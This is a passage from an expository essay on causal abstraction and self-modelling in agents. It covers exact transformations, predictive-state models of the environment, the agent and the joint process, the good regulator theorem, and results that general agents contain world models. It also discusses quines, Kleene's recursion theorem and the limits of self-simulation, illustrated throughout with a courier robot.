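Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate a failure of abstraction with cholesterol. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but in their dietary experiments, higher total cholesterol sometimes led to more disease and sometimes to less. The current consensus is that one component, LDL, is harmful and another, HDL, is protective. Two diets can raise the total equally, one through LDL and the other through HDL, with opposite effects on the heart. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no single effect, and no causal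 model that represents cholesterol only by its total can correctly predict the effects of both diets.

Summing or averaging variables sometimes gives an exact model. In another of their examples, many inputs have linear effects on many outputs, and every input has the same combined effect on all the outputs. The average output then depends only on the average input, apart from noise. A model of the two averages is therefore exact if the allowed interventions set all the inputs together, all the outputs together, or both. It would no longer be exact if interventions on a single input were also allowed, so the designer has to state which interventions the abstraction must handle.

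The translation ω must also respect the order of interventions. If one intervention adds a change to another, its coarse counterpart must add a change to the other's coarse counterpart. Suppose a detailed model has two variables, X₁ and X₂, with X₁ normally equal to 1, and the coarse model keeps only their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes the sum 0. The robot has only added a second change in the detailed model, but in the coarse model it would have to undo "set the sum to 1" before it could "set the sum to 0". A planner using the coarse model could wrongly conclude that the two changes conflict.

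### When the test is too easy

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. If two unrelated models each have one possible starting condition and allow no intervention except doing nothing, each ends in one definite state. A map that sends every state of one model to the final state of the other satisfies the equation, so each model is an exact transformation of the other. They rule out this example by requiring the condition to hold for every probability distribution over starting conditions.

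Choosing ω freely causes a different problem. Suppose two models each have two switches. In one model the second switch copies the first, and in the other the switches are independent. The copying model allows interventions only on its first switch, and the independent model allows only interventions that set both switches to the same value. If ω pairs these interventions, each model counts as an abstraction of the other even though the switches work differently. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from f. A detailed intervention corresponds to a coarse one only if f maps the states compatible with the detailed intervention to exactly the states compatible with the coarse one. They also require f to reach every coarse state, so that each has a detailed counterpart.

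Their strictest definition, constructive abstraction, sorts the detailed variables into separate groups and computes each coarse variable from its own group. It also requires every intervention on the coarse variables to have a detailed counterpart. Many useful abstractions don't meet this definition. For example, a falling object's velocity, height and mass determine its kinetic and potential energy, but mass contributes to both energies, so the detailed variables can't be split into a separate group for each. Setting the mass alone still leaves every pair of energies possible, so the derived ω maps it to no intervention, even though changing the mass changes the energies. The energy model still works if the allowed interventions set velocity, height and mass together.

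A self-simulating agent may want to ask about its rules as well as its actions. For example, it might ask, "What if I turned back below 10 instead of below 20?" Answering this requires replacing one equation with another, rather than with a fixed value. This is called a soft intervention, and *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) extends Beckers and Halpern's definitions to cover it.

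### A language model and a coin

*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) applies causal abstraction to a language model that simulates a fair coin. The language model gives probabilities for the next word or part of a word, and a sampling rule picks one. The example also requires an observer with a causal model of the coin and a map from the language model's outputs to heads and tails.

In the observer's model, a coin starts in a state that causes heads or one that causes tails, each with probability 1/2. The observer prompts the language model with "flip a coin", "toss a coin" or "simulate a coin", each equally often. Simmons counts the language model as a simulation of the coin for this observer if its mapped outputs have the same distribution as the outcomes in the observer's model. It is an approximate simulation if the distance between the two distributions is below a chosen tolerance.

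Several language models fail the test, for different reasons. One gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. A sampling rule that always takes the more likely word always outputs "Heads", and Simmons measured a total variation distance of 0.5 from the fair coin. The distance fell to about 0.01 when the rule instead drew from the two most likely words in proportion to their probabilities. Another model gives "Heads" a probability of 0.9, so it fails even with proportional sampling. A third produces "H" and "T" equally often, and passes only if the observer's map includes these initials as well as the full words.

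Simmons thinks the third case illustrates a general claim that simulation is, for practical purposes, relative to an observer, so the same system can simulate a coin for one person and not for another. He lists this claim among his background assumptions and defends it only briefly, by noting that researchers disagree about whether language models simulate people. This is weak evidence, because people also disagree when one side is wrong.

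In the case of the initials, the dependence on an observer is harmless, because anyone can check whether the condition holds once the observer has chosen a coin model, a map and a tolerance. The stricter observer could learn to read "H" as heads without any change to the language model.

The definition also depends on the observer in a more serious way. It compares the language model with the observer's beliefs about the coin, not with the coin itself. An observer who wrongly believes that coins land heads nine times in ten would count the 0.9 model as a perfect simulation. This may help explain why people see a likeness, but an agent that acts on its simulation needs the simulation to match the world. The courier still loses 5 when it turns back, however well the simulation matched its beliefs.

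The coin example is also a weak test of causal structure. Simmons leaves out interventions to keep the note short, so the language model only has to match one distribution, as in Beckers and Halpern's example of unrelated models. If someone places the coin so that it must land heads, the same three prompts still produce heads half the time, an error of 0.5. An observer could add a prompt describing how the coin was placed, and the language model might then respond correctly, but the example does not test this.

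Even a full set of interventions leaves a problem if the observer can choose any map. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reviews the old argument that a rock implements every computation because someone could pair the successive positions of its atoms with the steps of any program. The natural reply is that the pairing must also hold for what would have happened under other conditions. Hilary Putnam argued that an observer who can define the rock's states arbitrarily can meet even this requirement.

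Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a version of this for neural networks. Under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched with any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They also tested language models with random weights on identifying the indirect object of a sentence. They copied internal activity from one run into another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. With sufficiently complex maps, the match was 100 per cent, although the untrained models could not do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match.

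Restricting the maps, for example to linear ones, removes the problem, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, suggest approaching such questions through generalisation and prediction. One test along these lines is to choose the map using some cases and check whether it predicts the results of interventions on new ones. There is no reason to expect a map to pass this test if the map, rather than the system, supplies the computation.

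Simmons's claim therefore holds in a limited form. Someone's questions and tolerance for error determine whether a simulation is good enough, but not whether its answers are correct. A self-simulating agent also has less freedom than an outside observer to interpret its simulation. In the courier's simulation, "turn back" stands for the command that makes its motors turn the robot around, so if the simulated robot keeps driving and the real one turns back, the forecast is wrong however the simulation is interpreted.

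### Two battery levels

Like the bug with red parcels, the charging rule can ruin an abstraction that works perfectly for the environment. Suppose the courier is three cells from the door when it receives an offer, and its battery reads either 15 or 25. At either reading, it has more than enough charge to reach the door, and each drive command moves it one cell and uses one battery unit. For this trip, the environment model can merge the two readings without error. The merger would fail only on a drive of more than 15 cells, where a courier that started at 15 would run out of power.

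The self-model cannot merge the readings 15 and 25. The robot turns back at 15, because the reading is below 20, but at 25 it keeps going and arrives with 22. A self-model with one merged state has to assign a single probability of turning back, while the true probability is 1 at 15 and 0 at 25. A probability of 0.5 is off by 0.5 at both readings, and any other value is off by more at one of them.

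When the two models run together, the error per step is at most the sum of their errors. Here the environment model has no error and the self-model has an error of at least 0.5, so after two steps the simple bound does not rule out any answer.

The merger also leads to bad decisions. The courier should accept the job at a reading of 25, where it gains 10, and decline it at 15, where accepting loses 5, but with one merged state it must treat both readings the same. If half its past offers in this state came at each reading, the model predicts success with probability 0.5 and values acceptance at 2.5, so the courier accepts every time and loses 5 whenever the reading is 15. If fewer than a third came at 25, it declines every time and misses a guaranteed gain of 10 whenever the reading is 25. More experience does not help, because it only improves the estimate of how often each reading occurs.

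Interventions show why the same merger is safe for one model and not for the other. The question "what would happen if I drove forward three times?" fixes all three actions, which overrides the charging rule. The answer is "I would reach the door" at both readings, so the merged state gives the correct answer. The question "what would happen if I accepted?" fixes only the first decision and leaves the rest to the charging rule, so the answer depends on the reading. A designer who tested the abstraction only with complete sequences of actions would miss this problem.

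The repair is to give the courier one more fact, whether the battery will stay at 20 or above all the way to the door. That fact doesn't help predict what a command to drive will do, so a method that looks for the smallest accurate environment model would discard it.

The right abstraction also depends on the robot's policy. If the designer lowered the charging threshold from 20 to 10, the robot would finish the job from either reading, and the self-model could merge the two readings for this trip. The streets, the battery and the environment model would not change.

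## Models of the environment, of the agent, and of the two together

In the example of the two battery readings, the designer began with a list of detailed states and chose which to merge. An agent that cannot see the whole state of its world has no such list and has to build its states from its history alone.

Baltieri and colleagues build models of the environment, of the agent, and of the two together with tools from computational mechanics. They put two histories in the same state if both lead to the same predictions. The states therefore depend on what the agent predicts.

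### Three prediction problems

Let h and h′ be two histories that end just before step t. An environment model predicts observations from actions, so h and h′ share an environment state if

P(oₜ, oₜ₊₁, … | aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, h) = P(oₜ, oₜ₊₁, … | aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, h′)

for every sequence of future actions. The actions are inputs. The equation concerns what the agent would observe if it took them, whether or not it ever would. Later inputs do not affect earlier outputs, so including the whole future sequence gives nothing away.

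An agent model predicts actions from observations. The histories share an agent state if

P(aₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₂, … | oₜ, oₜ₊₁, …, h) = P(aₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₂, … | oₜ, oₜ₊₁, …, h′)

for every sequence of future observations. The actions start one step later than the observations because the agent sees oₜ before it chooses aₜ₊₁.

A joint model has no inputs. It predicts the stream of actions and observations that this agent and this environment will produce together, and h and h′ share a joint state if

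P(aₜ, oₜ, aₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, … | h) = P(aₜ, oₜ, aₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, … | h′)

Researchers in computational mechanics call these groups of histories causal states, but the definition involves only prediction, so "predictive states" is a clearer name. Once the agent knows the current state, the rest of its history doesn't improve its predictions. Any other summary of the history that predicts equally well must also separate histories that belong to different states. The agent can discard its history as it goes, because the current state, together with the latest action and observation, determines the next state.

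For the environment, this construction matches the predictive state representation, an older idea in reinforcement learning. It describes a history by the results of tests, such as how likely certain observations are if the agent takes certain actions. Baltieri and colleagues apply the same idea to the agent, with tests of how likely certain actions are if the agent receives certain observations.

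The groupings can differ in either direction. With the red-parcel bug, the agent model must keep the parcel's colour, but the environment model can drop it. The reverse happens if the courier has learned whether the harbour bridge is open but never drives to the harbour or reacts to the news. The environment model must keep this fact to predict what would happen if the courier drove to the bridge, while the agent and joint models can drop it.

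### A bit that the agent can reset or hold

Baltieri and colleagues illustrate the three models with an environment that contains a single hidden bit. Action 0 resets the bit to the result of a fair coin toss, and action 1 leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent receives a noisy reading of the bit. The error rate can be anywhere between 0 and 1/2, and the numbers below use 0.1.

After a reset, the odds that the bit is 1 are even. A reading of 1 is nine times as likely if the bit is 1 as if it is 0, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by 9. A reading of 0 divides them by 9. If the agent keeps holding the bit and keeps reading 1, its evidence accumulates.

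| Readings of 1 in a row, from the reset on | Odds that the bit is 1 | Probability that the next hold gives a reading of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.8200 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 0.8902 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 0.8989 |
| 4 | 6,561 to 1 | 0.8999 |

The probability in the last column approaches 0.9 but never reaches it. The prediction about the next hold therefore differs in every row, so each row needs its own environment state. Since the environment model must cover every sequence of actions, including a million consecutive holds, it needs infinitely many states.

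The bit has only two values, but the model needs more because the agent cannot see the bit and must track how strong its evidence is. In this example, the evidence amounts to a whole number, the number of 1 readings minus the number of 0 readings since the last reset. The infinite model is a counter of this difference with no upper or lower limit. An agent whose counter stopped at 4 and −4 would make serious errors only after rare runs of readings.

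### Five states for the joint process

Now a controller chooses the actions. It has three memory modes, α, β and γ. In α it resets the bit and moves to β. In β it holds the bit, then moves to γ if the reading is 1 or back to α if it is 0. In γ it holds the bit again and returns to α.

The agent model has one state for each mode, because the modes respond differently to the next reading. From α the controller's next action is always 1, and from γ it is always 0. From β the next action is the same as the reading.

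The joint model combines the controller's mode with the evidence about the bit, but only where that evidence affects what will actually happen.

| Joint state | Probability that the bit is 1 | Action | Probability of reading 1 | Next state after 1 | Next state after 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | irrelevant | 0 | 0.50 | β-high | β-low |
| β-high | 0.90 | 1 | 0.82 | γ-high | α |
| β-low | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 | γ-even | α |
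| γ-high | 0.99 | 1 | 0.89 | α | α |
| γ-even | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | α | α |

In α, evidence about the old bit doesn't matter because the controller is about to reset that bit. None of the five states can merge. Only α leads immediately to a reset. The two β states differ in their probability of reading 1, as do the two γ states. A β state can lead to a second hold, whereas a γ state always leads to a reset.

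A model of the agent and environment together can be smaller than a model of the environment alone. Here the joint model has five states, while the environment model has infinitely many, because the joint model only has to predict what this controller does, and the controller never holds the bit more than twice in a row.

Running separate environment and agent models side by side would require tracking more states than the joint model does. The controller can return to α with five different degrees of evidence about the old bit, so nine combinations of mode and evidence occur. The joint model merges the five combinations at α into one. An agent must keep them separate to predict what would happen if it held the bit at α instead of resetting it.

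### Leaving out the actions that the agent never takes

An environment model can be just as small if it covers only the agent's actual behaviour. Baltieri and colleagues call such a model support-restricted. An action is supported after history h if the agent takes it with a probability above zero. For a supported action, the joint process supplies the forecast:

P(o | a, h) = P(a, o | h) / P(a | h)

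where P(a | h) is the sum of P(a, o | h) over all observations o. For an unsupported action, the restricted model returns a special failure symbol, and it returns the same symbol for every action after that.

In the example, action 0 is supported in α and action 1 in the other four joint states. All five remain distinct in the restricted environment model. The two β states, for instance, still give different probabilities of reading 1 after a hold. Two holds in a row distinguish a β state from a γ state, because the second hold always fails from γ but can succeed from β. With the failure state, the restricted model has six states.

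The main theorem is that the joint model determines the restricted environment model. If two histories share a joint state, they also share a restricted environment state, so the restricted model has at most one more state than the joint model. The joint model also determines all the transition probabilities.

The proof compares two histories, h and h′, that share a joint state.

1. The probability of each next pair (a, o) is the same after both histories. Adding up over the observations shows that P(a | h) = P(a | h′) for every action, so both histories support the same actions.
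2. If an action is unsupported, the restricted model returns failure after both histories, now and for ever.
3. If it is supported, the division above has the same numerator and denominator for both histories, so the forecasts for the next observation agree.
4. Suppose the agent takes a supported action a and observes o. The two extended histories again give the same predictions for the joint stream, so they share a joint state too, and the argument applies to the next step.

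Repeating this shows that the forecasts agree for every finite sequence of actions, and therefore for the whole future. The same argument with actions and observations exchanged proves the corresponding theorem for a restricted agent model. In the example, noise makes every sequence of readings possible, so the restricted agent model keeps its three states and adds a failure state. If the environment could only return 0, the controller would never enter γ, and the model would drop γ.

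The restricted environment model contains some information about the agent, since its failures show which actions the agent never takes. It does not record how often the agent takes the others. Suppose the courier uses the main road with probability 0.3 when the parcel is red and 0.7 when it is blue, and the colour has no other effect. The joint model must include the colour, but the restricted environment model can omit it.

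The drawback of the smaller model is that it makes no predictions about actions the agent never takes. Suppose a third hold in a row always set the bit to 0. The controller never holds three times in a row, so the joint process and the restricted model would stay the same. Only the unrestricted environment model would change, so no method can recover it from the joint process alone.

This is a serious limitation for an agent that simulates itself in order to choose. If its policy is deterministic, it can take only one action after each history. A courier that accepts every offer could use a restricted model to forecast its day, but the model would return failure for "decline", so the courier could not compare the two options.

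Random exploration removes the failures, but it also removes the reduction in states. If the controller took the other action with probability 0.001 in every mode, arbitrarily long runs of holds would be possible, and the restricted model would again need infinitely many states. The number of states an exact model needs can therefore depend on behaviour that almost never occurs.

The distinction also matters to anyone looking for a world model inside a trained network. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact representation learned from an agent's recorded behaviour may describe the joint process rather than how the environment would respond to other actions.

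### Does a good regulator need a model?

A theorist can define all three models for any agent, but the agent doesn't have to contain them. For example, the controller with three modes stores no probabilities about the bit. But an agent that is good enough at its task may have to contain a model.

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby stated their claim in the title of a 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes their set-up as three random variables: a system, a regulator that responds to it, and an output that depends on both. The usual example, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, is a thermostat that responds to changes in the outside temperature. A regulator is good if it minimises the entropy of the output, a measure of how unpredictable the output is.

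By the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators follow a fixed rule R = f(S), where S is the state of the system and R is the response. Suppose a regulator chose at random between two responses to the same state. If the responses led to different outputs, shifting probability towards one of them would make the output more predictable, so the regulator was not the best. If they led to the same output, the regulator would be simpler and do equally well by always using one of them. Conant and Ashby regarded f as a model of the system because it maps the system's states to the regulator's responses.

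That is much less than the title suggests. As Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, the theorem covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. The rule f can also be constant. In a room so well insulated that the weather has no effect, "leave the heating off" is a perfect rule, but it contains no information about the weather.

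John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), objects to Conant and Ashby's use of the word "model". People usually make a model by working out a system's variables or structure from partial information. He argues that if Conant and Ashby meant this, their claim is false. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main theorem correct but trivial. The criterion for a good regulator is also odd, because a room's temperature has as little entropy when a thermostat always keeps it at 5 degrees as when it always keeps it at 20.

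Virgo and colleagues replace the theorem with one about belief. Their agent and environment are deterministic, and an observer chooses a "good set" of combined states, such as all those in which the courier's battery is above zero. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty part of the good set is closed, meaning that the combined system never leaves that part if it starts there. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the closed part. If the system starts in the closed part, this belief never excludes the environment's true state, even as sensor input changes the agent's internal state.

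This theorem applies to every good regulator, but the belief may be as trivial as "the environment could be in any state". Virgo and colleagues use such trivial beliefs to account for apparent counterexamples such as Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines whose sensors drive their motors directly. The belief also depends on the observer, who chose the good set and the closed part of it.

In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) object that frameworks of this kind assume a successful regulator and do not explain how one arises. The theorem shows that the agent can always be described in terms of beliefs, but not that it computes anything with them.

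### What competence at many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reach a stronger conclusion in *General agents contain world models* for agents that can pursue many goals, whereas a regulator has one task. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) presented the same result as *General agents need world models*.

The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can see the state and can eventually get from any state to any other, so the environment can't include a canal that the robot can fall into but never leave. The agent receives a goal as well as the history and chooses its actions without randomness.

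A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the depot eventually, then turn left", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent must be competent at every goal up to depth n, which means that its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. Let P be the true probability of moving from one state to another after a given action. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ such that

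|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.045 at depth 101 and 0.014 at depth 1,001. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it meets that standard at depth 901, the error is still at most 0.045.

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose an observer wants to know how often someone answers a door. The observer offers the courier a choice of goals: turn left now and then get at most k answers from 100 rings, or turn right now and then get more than k. If the true probability is 0.9, an optimal courier turns right for every k up to 89 and left from 90 onwards. The observer can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.9, using only the courier's first action for each k. A less competent courier may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate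 less precise.

Such a switch requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if all goals concern only the next state, even an optimal agent's policy places no limits on the transition probabilities. To reach a state in one step, the agent has to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

They also tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The average error of the extracted models still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work, at least in small environments.

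The theorem allows large relative errors for rare events. With P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the error bound is 0.0047, almost five times P. A competent courier may therefore know very little about a rare accident. The extracted model may also fail to show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. If none of the courier's actions directly affected its warning lamp, the courier could be competent at every goal without knowing whether a low battery causes the lamp to light or the lit lamp causes the low battery.

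*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. With δ = 1/2, it could toss a coin between the two goals every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The agent also doesn't need to see the state, and the result holds even if every state produces the same observation.

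Cifuentes explains that even a blind agent must know its environment because the goals concern hidden states and have no deadline. After its first action, the agent can do no better than move at random until it has made the required attempts, and it may achieve the goal without knowing that it has. Its only skill is choosing the more likely goal at the start. If the goals concerned observations instead, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden states. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for slowness.

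This explanation weakens the more ambitious reading of the theorem. The test goals are close to direct questions about the transition probabilities, so an agent unsurprisingly needs that information to answer them. Cifuentes reduces the number of goals required. For deterministic agents, choices between two sequences, such as r successes in a row or s failures in a row, are enough. But these are still questions about probabilities, and it remains unclear how much an agent must know if it is competent only at ordinary tasks.

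Richens and colleagues say that the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, so "contain" describes their result more accurately than "need".

The agents in the theorem must handle a wider range of goals than the reset-and-hold controller. The controller behaves in one fixed way, and its joint process gives no information about a third hold. The agents must be able to take any action in any state, many times over, if a goal requires it, so their policies determine an environment model that covers every action.

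### Competence without a self-model

None of these theorems shows that an agent must have a self-model. Conant and Ashby's rule maps the system's states to responses. Virgo and colleagues include agents that regulate themselves, such as an organism that controls its own body temperature, but the belief in their theorem is about the environment. Richens and colleagues recover P, which predicts the next state given the action.

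In one sense, every agent contains a perfect model of its own behaviour, namely its policy. Anyone who could run the policy on invented histories could predict all the agent's actions, and could simulate the joint process by adding the extracted environment model. But the agent may be unable to do this itself. For example, the part of the courier that evaluates offers may have no access to the charging rule.

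A similar argument might still show that some decisions require information about oneself. Suppose an observer fixes the courier's loss for giving up at 5 and varies the payment for a completed delivery. A courier that succeeds with probability 0.2 should accept only if the payment is above 20. If it declines 19 and accepts 21, its choices imply a success probability between 0.19 and 0.21. It couldn't make these choices using a model of the streets that predicts a success probability of 0.9.

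But the argument needs a different standard of competence. Richens and colleagues compare the agent with the best possible policy, which might not include the charging rule. By their standard, the courier's habit of turning back is a shortfall in performance, which increases δ. A standard that required a self-model would have to take the habit as given and measure how well the courier makes decisions in spite of it. Even then, the courier's choices would reveal only how often it succeeds, not whether it fails because of traffic or because it turns back.

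## Exact self-simulation and its limits

The part of the courier that evaluates offers may have no access to the charging rule, but that is a design choice. A programmer can easily give any program a complete copy of its own text. Running that text to find out what the program will do takes much more computation, and no program can be sure of correctly answering certain questions about itself.

### A program that prints itself

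A program can't store its whole text between quotation marks, because the copy would be as long as the program and leave no room for anything else.

The solution is to store part of the text and compute the rest. One line of Python is enough:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The stored text, s, is a template with a gap marked %r. The last command uses s twice, as the template and as the text that fills the gap. It adds the quotation marks, turns the double %% into a single %, and prints the result, which is the same line, character for character. Programmers call such a program a quine.

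*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compares a quine to the self-reproducing machine that John von Neumann began developing in the late 1940s. Von Neumann's machine carries a blueprint of its working parts. A copier duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, a constructor follows one copy to build new parts, and a controller attaches the other copy to the finished machine. The blueprint doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier supplies the new machine's blueprint.

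A robot can also get a description of itself from outside. *Machine Self-Reference* describes a robot that looks in a mirror and copies its own program onto a board, correcting for the reversal. Because the copy is on the board, it doesn't have to fit inside the robot. The robot can then use the copy in any computation.

### The recursion theorem

Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can do anything with its own text that it could do with any other text. *The Recursion Theorem*, an online chapter on computability, states his result as follows. For every program p with two inputs, there is a program q such that

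q(w) ≃ p(q, w) for every input w

On the right, q stands for the text of the program. The sign ≃ means that the two sides either give the same output or both run forever. The designer writes p as if it will be given the text of q, and Kleene's second recursion theorem supplies a q that does not need to be given its own text.

The proof extends the self-printing program. *A machine that prints its own description* builds q from three parts, P, B and T, which run one after another. T is the program p. The tape, which serves as the machine's memory, changes like this:

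| Moment | Contents of the tape |
|---|---|
| Start | w |
| After P | the text of B and T, then w |
| After B | the text of P, B and T, then w |
| After T | the output of p, given the text of q and the input w |

P prints a fixed text, which is the text of B and T. B reads that text, works out which program would have printed it, and writes that program's text in front. That program is P, so the tape now holds the text of all three parts. There is no regress because B follows a general rule that works for any printed text, so the designer can write B and T first and then write P to print them.

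### The introspection program

An agent could use its own code to simulate itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a program that does this for a limited number of steps, T, and they credit the name "introspection" to Nigel Cutland, who wrote a textbook on computability. Let p(q, w) be the instruction "simulate q on input w for at most T steps, then output a record of the run". Kleene's theorem directly gives a program q that, on input w, carries out p(q, w) and so simulates itself.

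Zhang and colleagues instead start from a related result, usually called Rogers's theorem. It states that for every computable function f that turns program texts into program texts and always finishes, there is a program e that computes the same function as f(e). Their f outputs a record of the simulated run paired with the original text. But that pair is not the text of a program that carries out the simulation, so the theorem doesn't show that e simulates itself. Letting f(x) be the text of a program that simulates x for at most T steps corrects this. The self-improvement programs that they build on this one need the same correction.

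The correction also changes the reason for the limit T. Zhang and colleagues argue that without a limit, f might never finish, and the theorem would not apply. But writing the text of an unlimited simulator always finishes, even if running the simulator does not. Kleene's version also allows a p that sometimes runs forever. So a program that simulates itself without a limit exists, but it never produces an output, because it would first have to finish simulating itself producing that output. The limit is there to make the program stop, so it must be an upper limit, although Zhang and colleagues at one point write "at least" T steps.

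### Having the text without knowing the result

The record that an introspection program produces covers only part of its run and leaves out its output. Suppose the program needs 1,000 steps to write out its own text and 10 steps to simulate each step of a run, and T is 5,000. Its whole run then takes at least 51,000 steps, but the record covers only the first 5,000. In those steps, the program writes out its text and then simulates its own first 400 steps, during which the simulated copy is still writing out its text. A larger T doesn't bring the output into the record, because the whole run is always more than ten times as long as the part it simulates.

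This follows from counting steps. Suppose a run of N steps contained a step-by-step simulation of all N steps, plus w steps of other work, such as reading the result. Simulating a step takes at least one step, so

N ≥ N + w

which is impossible if w is above zero. A program that never stops can keep simulating itself for ever, but it falls further and further behind. At 10 steps for each simulated step, it has reached only step 100,000 of its own past by step 1,000,000. It would have been cheaper to remember that step.

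The counting argument applies only to step-by-step simulation. A program may be able to predict its result without simulating every step. For example, if the courier's text contains the line "if the battery is below 20, turn back", the courier can predict its next action from a battery reading of 15 without running the rest of the software.

### What abstraction saves

The counting argument matters most when the agent's later decisions also depend on self-simulation. The courier's charging rule takes little computation to simulate. But if the robot may receive a second offer on the way, and would decide about it by simulating itself again, then the simulated robot needs a self-model, and the robot inside that self-model needs another.

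This is affordable if each model is much cheaper than the one above it. Suppose the agent spends C steps on its own work, and each nested model costs a tenth of the level above, not counting the models inside it. All the models together cost

C/10 + C/100 + C/1,000 + … = C/9

With a budget of 10 million steps, the agent can spend 9 million on its own work and 1 million on all its self-models. The first self-model gets 900,000 steps, and the models nested inside it get 90,000, 9,000, 900, 90 and 9. A seventh model would get less than one step, so the sixth needs a fixed answer, such as "always decline", in place of a further model.

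If the top level uses resources C and each model uses a fraction r of the resources of the level above, an infinite series of nested models uses C · r / (1 − r) in total. This equals C when r is 1/2 and 9C when r is 0.9. It grows without limit as r approaches 1, where each model uses as many resources as the level it models.

The share has to cover every run of the simulation. If the courier compares two options with 50 runs each, each run gets 9,000 of the 900,000 steps at the first level.

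Unless an agent wastes computation, a model of it that uses less computation must sometimes reach different decisions. If a model that used a tenth of the computation always reached the agent's decisions, the agent could use the model to decide and save the other nine tenths.

Suppose the first model rounds the battery reading to the nearest ten. It treats 15 to 19 as 20, so it predicts that the robot will keep driving when the real robot would turn back. The second model, which sits inside the first, records only whether the battery is at least half full, and predicts "turn back" whenever it is not. At a reading of 40, the first model applies the charging rule correctly. But when the second offer arrives, the simulated robot consults the second model, expects to turn back and declines. The real robot would consult the first model and accept. The first model therefore mispredicts the robot's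 decision at 40 because the model inside it is too crude. An agent has to include errors of this kind when it estimates how quickly its self-model's errors add up over a run.

### A finite hierarchy of self-models

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) also stops the regress after a finite number of levels. The agent's representation r⁽⁰⁾ describes the world it can observe, r⁽¹⁾ describes r⁽⁰⁾, and so on up to r⁽ᵏ⁾. The agent chooses the action with the best expected result according to r⁽ᵏ⁾. Chattopadhyay calls this a "finite self-referential loop". The paper doesn't specify what resources each level needs or how much detail a level may leave out, so we can't tell whether an agent would have enough resources to run the hierarchy.

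He measures accuracy only on the futures that matter most for his definition of intelligence. A "rare-valid" future is one that is unlikely without the agent's influence but satisfies the rules of its domain, such as the laws of physics or the grammar of a language. Let δ be the total probability of these futures without the agent. The fidelity Φ is the share of δ from futures that the agent's model identifies as possible targets. The lift is the increase in their total probability when the agent acts, divided by δ.

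Chattopadhyay's first theorem assumes that the agent can multiply the probability of an identified future by at most α, and can't raise the probability of the others at all. Then

lift ≤ (α − 1) · Φ

For example, let δ be 0.01, α be 20 and Φ be 0.5. The identified half can rise from 0.005 to 0.1, and the other half stays at 0.005 or less. The total is at most 0.105, a lift of 9.5. A second theorem gives a lower limit on the lift if the agent has a policy that reliably raises the probability of the identified futures.

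Chattopadhyay's theorems don't support his conclusion that, under these assumptions, high intelligence on his measure requires recursive self-simulation. They require the model to identify certain futures, which a model of the environment alone might do, and the formulas would be the same without any self-model. The first theorem also assumes most of its conclusion, because it rules out an agent that makes good futures more likely through a habit it has no model of. The courier's charging rule could be such a habit, since it keeps the robot from running out of power even if no model represents the rule.

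Fidelity is also a weak test of a self-model. A model that labels every possible future as a target has a fidelity of 1, because the measure doesn't count false alarms. The calculation takes both the rare-valid futures and their probabilities from the simulation, so a model can have a fidelity of 1 and still be wrong about the world.

### Doing the opposite

Some limits would remain even with unlimited computing time and memory. Suppose a program D takes the source code of any robot and the offer it faces, and always halts and outputs either "accept" or "decline" as its prediction. Then it is possible to build a robot that D gets wrong. The robot obtains its own source code, as the recursion theorem allows, runs D on that code and the offer, and does the opposite of what D predicts.

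Keller's lecture slides *The Recursion Theorem* (2010) use this argument to show that no program can decide, for every machine and input, whether the machine will accept the input. If such a program existed, one could build a machine that runs the program on the machine's own description and input, rejects if the program outputs "accepts", and accepts otherwise.

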